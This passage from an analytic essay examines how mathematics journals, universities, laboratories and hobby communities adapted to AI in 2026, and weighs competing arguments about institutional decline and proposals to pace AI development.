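Six probability theory journals acted together. One of them, *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, closed to new papers from 19 October to 8 November while its editors reviewed their policies. Sargsyan, in *ESAIM*, attributes the increase in submissions largely to AI. The journal kept handling revisions and papers already under review, so the closure was a pause to adapt rather than a collapse. The *American Journal of Political Science* followed in November with a cap on submissions (*New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, 2026).

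Several Chinese journals banned authors from using AI to write their papers, even just to polish the language. *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (钟, 2026) quotes the editors of one journal, who admitted that detection methods were too poor to identify every such paper. These bans may therefore mostly stop honest authors from using AI.

Limits protect referees by making authors wait, but nobody has yet shown whether they also protect the quality of refereeing. Journals could also be hollowed out, continuing to publish while their decisions matter less and less, if companies keep publishing the most important theorems themselves. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not submitted its results to journals at all, implying that the profession's norms were defunct. One release is not enough to establish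 that journals are being hollowed out.

### What OpenAI did with the mathematicians' advice

Mathematicians had tried to set terms before the release. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reported on proposed rules as early as June. In September the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), supported by the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed the profession and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), eight days after OpenAI announced that it was working with the group. The table compares the recommendations with what OpenAI did a week later, as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and by Leech and colleagues.

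| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use | Called it important to continue, and said it was working to release the model |
| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published both for ten results |
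| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave figures showing 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42% |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The group evidently had some influence on how OpenAI published its results, but not on whether the company kept testing such problems. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in the group, defended its independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He acknowledged that the original impetus had come from OpenAI, but wrote that members took no money and had accepted no limits on what they could say, apart from confidentiality. If he is right, the group was free to give honest advice, and its weakness was that OpenAI did not have to take it.

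Funding is a more plausible route to capture. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed cash, tools and computing. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, points out that the companies supplying the tools are also helping to pay for the standards meant to govern them. The foundation runs the programme, and the first test of its independence will be whether it funds work that either company dislikes.

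### Jobs for mathematicians

For decades, mathematics departments have hired and promoted people mainly for proving theorems first. A model that can prove a theorem in three hours makes this a poor test of ability. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the recommendations of 32 mathematicians who met little more than two weeks after OpenAI's release. They wanted departments to give credit for explaining proofs, asking good questions and maintaining shared libraries of Lean proofs. They also suggested that departments might, for now, accept research statements that don't mention future research, apparently because they found it hard to predict what mathematicians would be working on in a few years.

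In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) proposed that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. These are harder to fake with AI than a list of papers, but they take more of the examiners' time. The Harvard group accepted that its own reforms might temporarily increase the burden on staff.

Committees can write recommendations in days, but most departments hire once a year and a doctorate takes about five years. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), doctoral student Amit Harlev therefore urged departments to change their job advertisements in the current hiring season. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) expected graduate students to suffer most. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts that he feared bright young people might no longer have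 enough reason to spend years learning the subject. If he is right, the profession could keep its journals and professors for decades while losing the supply of people who understand new proofs.

### A hobby that lost its community

Some hobbyists reconstruct the source code of old video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a program can compare the reconstructed game with the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match.

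On 15 October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site said that AI had broken the community side of the work. The reconstruction continued, faster than before, so this was a replacement if the only test is whether the work gets done. But the volunteers had also taught one another and enjoyed solving hard problems together. No obvious successor has taken over that role, and for the site's members the closure looks like a small collapse.

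Closing a hobby site is easy, and its members can organise something else. But the case shows that output can be a misleading measure of an institution. Someone who counted only reconstructed games would have concluded that the community was doing better than ever.

### Laboratories and computing degrees

In most sciences, a computer cannot check a result the way Lean checks a proof. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

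Suppose a project needs five months of reading, coding and analysis, and five months of experiments. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes five and a half months instead of ten. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take five months. A tenfold increase in code, like the one Jack Clark described at Anthropic, can therefore accompany a much smaller increase in finished science.

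The survey shows laboratories adapting, though unevenly. Scientists estimated their own time savings, and Google sells AI, so the seven-hour figure could be too high. The growing backlogs are more convincing, because Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. A backlog can be harmless, though, if scientists test the best ideas first and drop the rest.

The evidence from universities is harder to interpret. National Student Clearinghouse figures released in October show that undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years. That implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline sped up. Graduate enrolment in computing fell by 27% over the two years. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

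Press reports, such as Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), attribute the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. There are at least two other possible causes. One is the wider technology job market, which computing enrolment has followed before. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new computer science majors at US research departments halved between 2000 and 2006, after the dot-com crash, and later recovered. The present fall comes after several years of layoffs at technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The other possible cause is stricter visa policies, which could explain part of the steeper graduate decline because many graduate students in computing come from abroad.

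Visas cannot explain much of the fall in undergraduate enrolment, because most undergraduates are American. Separating the effect of AI from that of an ordinary hiring slump is much harder, because students respond to the job market they expect, and AI is part of that expectation. If computing jobs recover and enrolment does not, the case for AI as the cause will be stronger.

Either way, universities are still teaching. If students are choosing other subjects, universities can adapt by moving staff and money to those subjects. But a student who began in 2026 will usually graduate in about 2030, so students have to guess what work will exist then, and their universities can't tell them.

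### The case that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey expect much worse for the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life. They think the strength of such institutions is that they can change while people continue to accept their authority. This depends on transparency, cooperation and accountability, which in turn depend on people dealing with one another, questioning decisions and taking intellectual risks.

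In their account, AI damages these relationships in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it. It cuts decisions short by supplying an answer without the argument that might have exposed a mistake. And it isolates people, who have less reason to consult a colleague when they can ask a machine. An institution that loses its experts, internal debate and working relationships can no longer correct itself.

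Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* stresses that this harm does not require misuse, because in most cases AI is working as intended. Banning deepfakes or building a better chatbot would therefore not remove the harm. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes the closing warning that, without rules to limit AI's spread, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

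The mechanism does not require AI to keep improving. A court could lose its expertise by using the models of 2025 for twenty years. Hartzog and Silbey's argument resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* in this respect, though it focuses more on how people make decisions than on who produces the wealth. Both arguments describe institutions gradually losing their function better than they describe sudden collapse.

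The closure of decomp.dev fits the claim about isolation, and Bradford's fear about training fits the claim about expertise. But AI has so far led mathematicians to cooperate more. Hundreds answered a survey within days, and Terence Tao publicised a shared project in which specialists revise and explain OpenAI's papers. If AI destroyed the capacity to adapt, mathematics should have been among the first fields where we saw this.

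Mathematics may not be typical, however. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and Lean can check one. A judge who adopts a machine's reasoning about a criminal sentence has no similar way to check it. Hartzog and Silbey's mechanism is therefore more plausible for courts and newspapers than for mathematics, but harder to test there, because those institutions were already in trouble. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, public trust in institutions had been falling year after year. To attribute a further fall to AI, researchers would have to compare institutions that use it heavily with similar ones that do not.

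### The case that people set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this leads to superintelligence.

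Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects society. A hospital cannot benefit from a better diagnostic model until doctors trust it, managers reorganise the work and someone accepts responsibility for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of what courts and governments do is open-ended, unlike proving theorems or reconstructing games.

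This challenges the gap model's premise that institutions have to cope with everything AI can do. If a capability affects a hospital only once the hospital adopts it, slow institutions also slow the change they have to deal with. The gap between what AI can do and what institutions are ready for could then be enormous and still do little harm.

The argument works well for laboratories, where AI still has to wait for experiments, but less well for journals. Authors' use of AI flooded the six probability journals with papers, whether or not the journals used it themselves. OpenAI published 722 papers without needing any journal's permission. An institution can control how quickly its own staff use a technology, but not how quickly outsiders use it to send papers, lawsuits or job applications. Courts and public agencies are exposed in the same way, since they generally have to accept what people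 file.

Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hartzog and Silbey want rules that keep AI from spreading through institutions. Both groups therefore agree that institutions need attention now, but Kapoor and colleagues think people still have time to reform them.

### Proposals to slow AI down

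Some people who build AI want to give institutions more time. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call.

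*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes possible legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposal is closer to the Crown's role in Karl Polanyi's account of enclosure, in which the Crown could slow the change but not stop it.

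If the waiting period were at least 60 days for every generation of models, there could be no more than about six generations a year, which would rule out a finite-time singularity under Toby Ord's condition on generation times. Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubled capability, a 60-day wait would allow a 64-fold increase in a year, and a 90-day wait would allow a 16-fold increase. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

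Ninety days would be enough for some institutions and far too short for others. AGMAI wrote its recommendations in little more than a week, and *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* gave itself three weeks to review its policies. No university can train a doctoral student in ninety days, and few legislatures can pass a complicated law. Amodei's plan needs legislation, so it depends on one of the slow institutions it is supposed to protect. Without an international agreement, companies outside the United States would not have to follow it.

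David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation has some basis. Safety rules could protect the large companies that proposed them, because those companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and they know enough about AI to influence how officials write the tests.

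However, the plan would burden the leading companies most. Anthropic and OpenAI would be among the first made to wait, and the government could stop their training. Whether the plan led to regulatory capture would depend partly on who appoints and pays the evaluators, whether the rules apply to small companies, and whether officials can refuse a powerful company and withstand the pressure that follows. Sacks's objection is a good reason for legislators to examine these details closely. It does not refute the argument that institutions need more time, which could be right even if Anthropic profited from the law.

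### Outcomes that take years to see

By early December 2026, only two months had passed since OpenAI released its papers. Adaptation and early hollowing out look much alike over so short a period. A journal that limits submissions may be protecting careful refereeing, or it may be starting to become irrelevant. One would need two years of data from after the release to tell which, covering how long the journal's reviews take, how many errors it misses, and whether mathematicians still care where a result appears.

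The cases are also a biased sample. They come from fields where AI is unusually capable or where people noticed a dramatic change, and none of them is a state, a court or a currency. So they can't be used to test the claim in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, which was about human affairs in general. An unnoticed success in a tax office or failure in a local court would probably not appear on the list.

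Some of the missing evidence will arrive on a known schedule. By mid-2027, offers from the current hiring season will show whether departments have followed the advice to stop rewarding only the first proof of a theorem. Figures for 2027 and 2028 will show whether enrolment in computing is recovering as it did after the dot-com crash. Most students who start a doctorate in mathematics in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s, and departments will not know until then how many of them can still understand a new proof without a machine to explain it.
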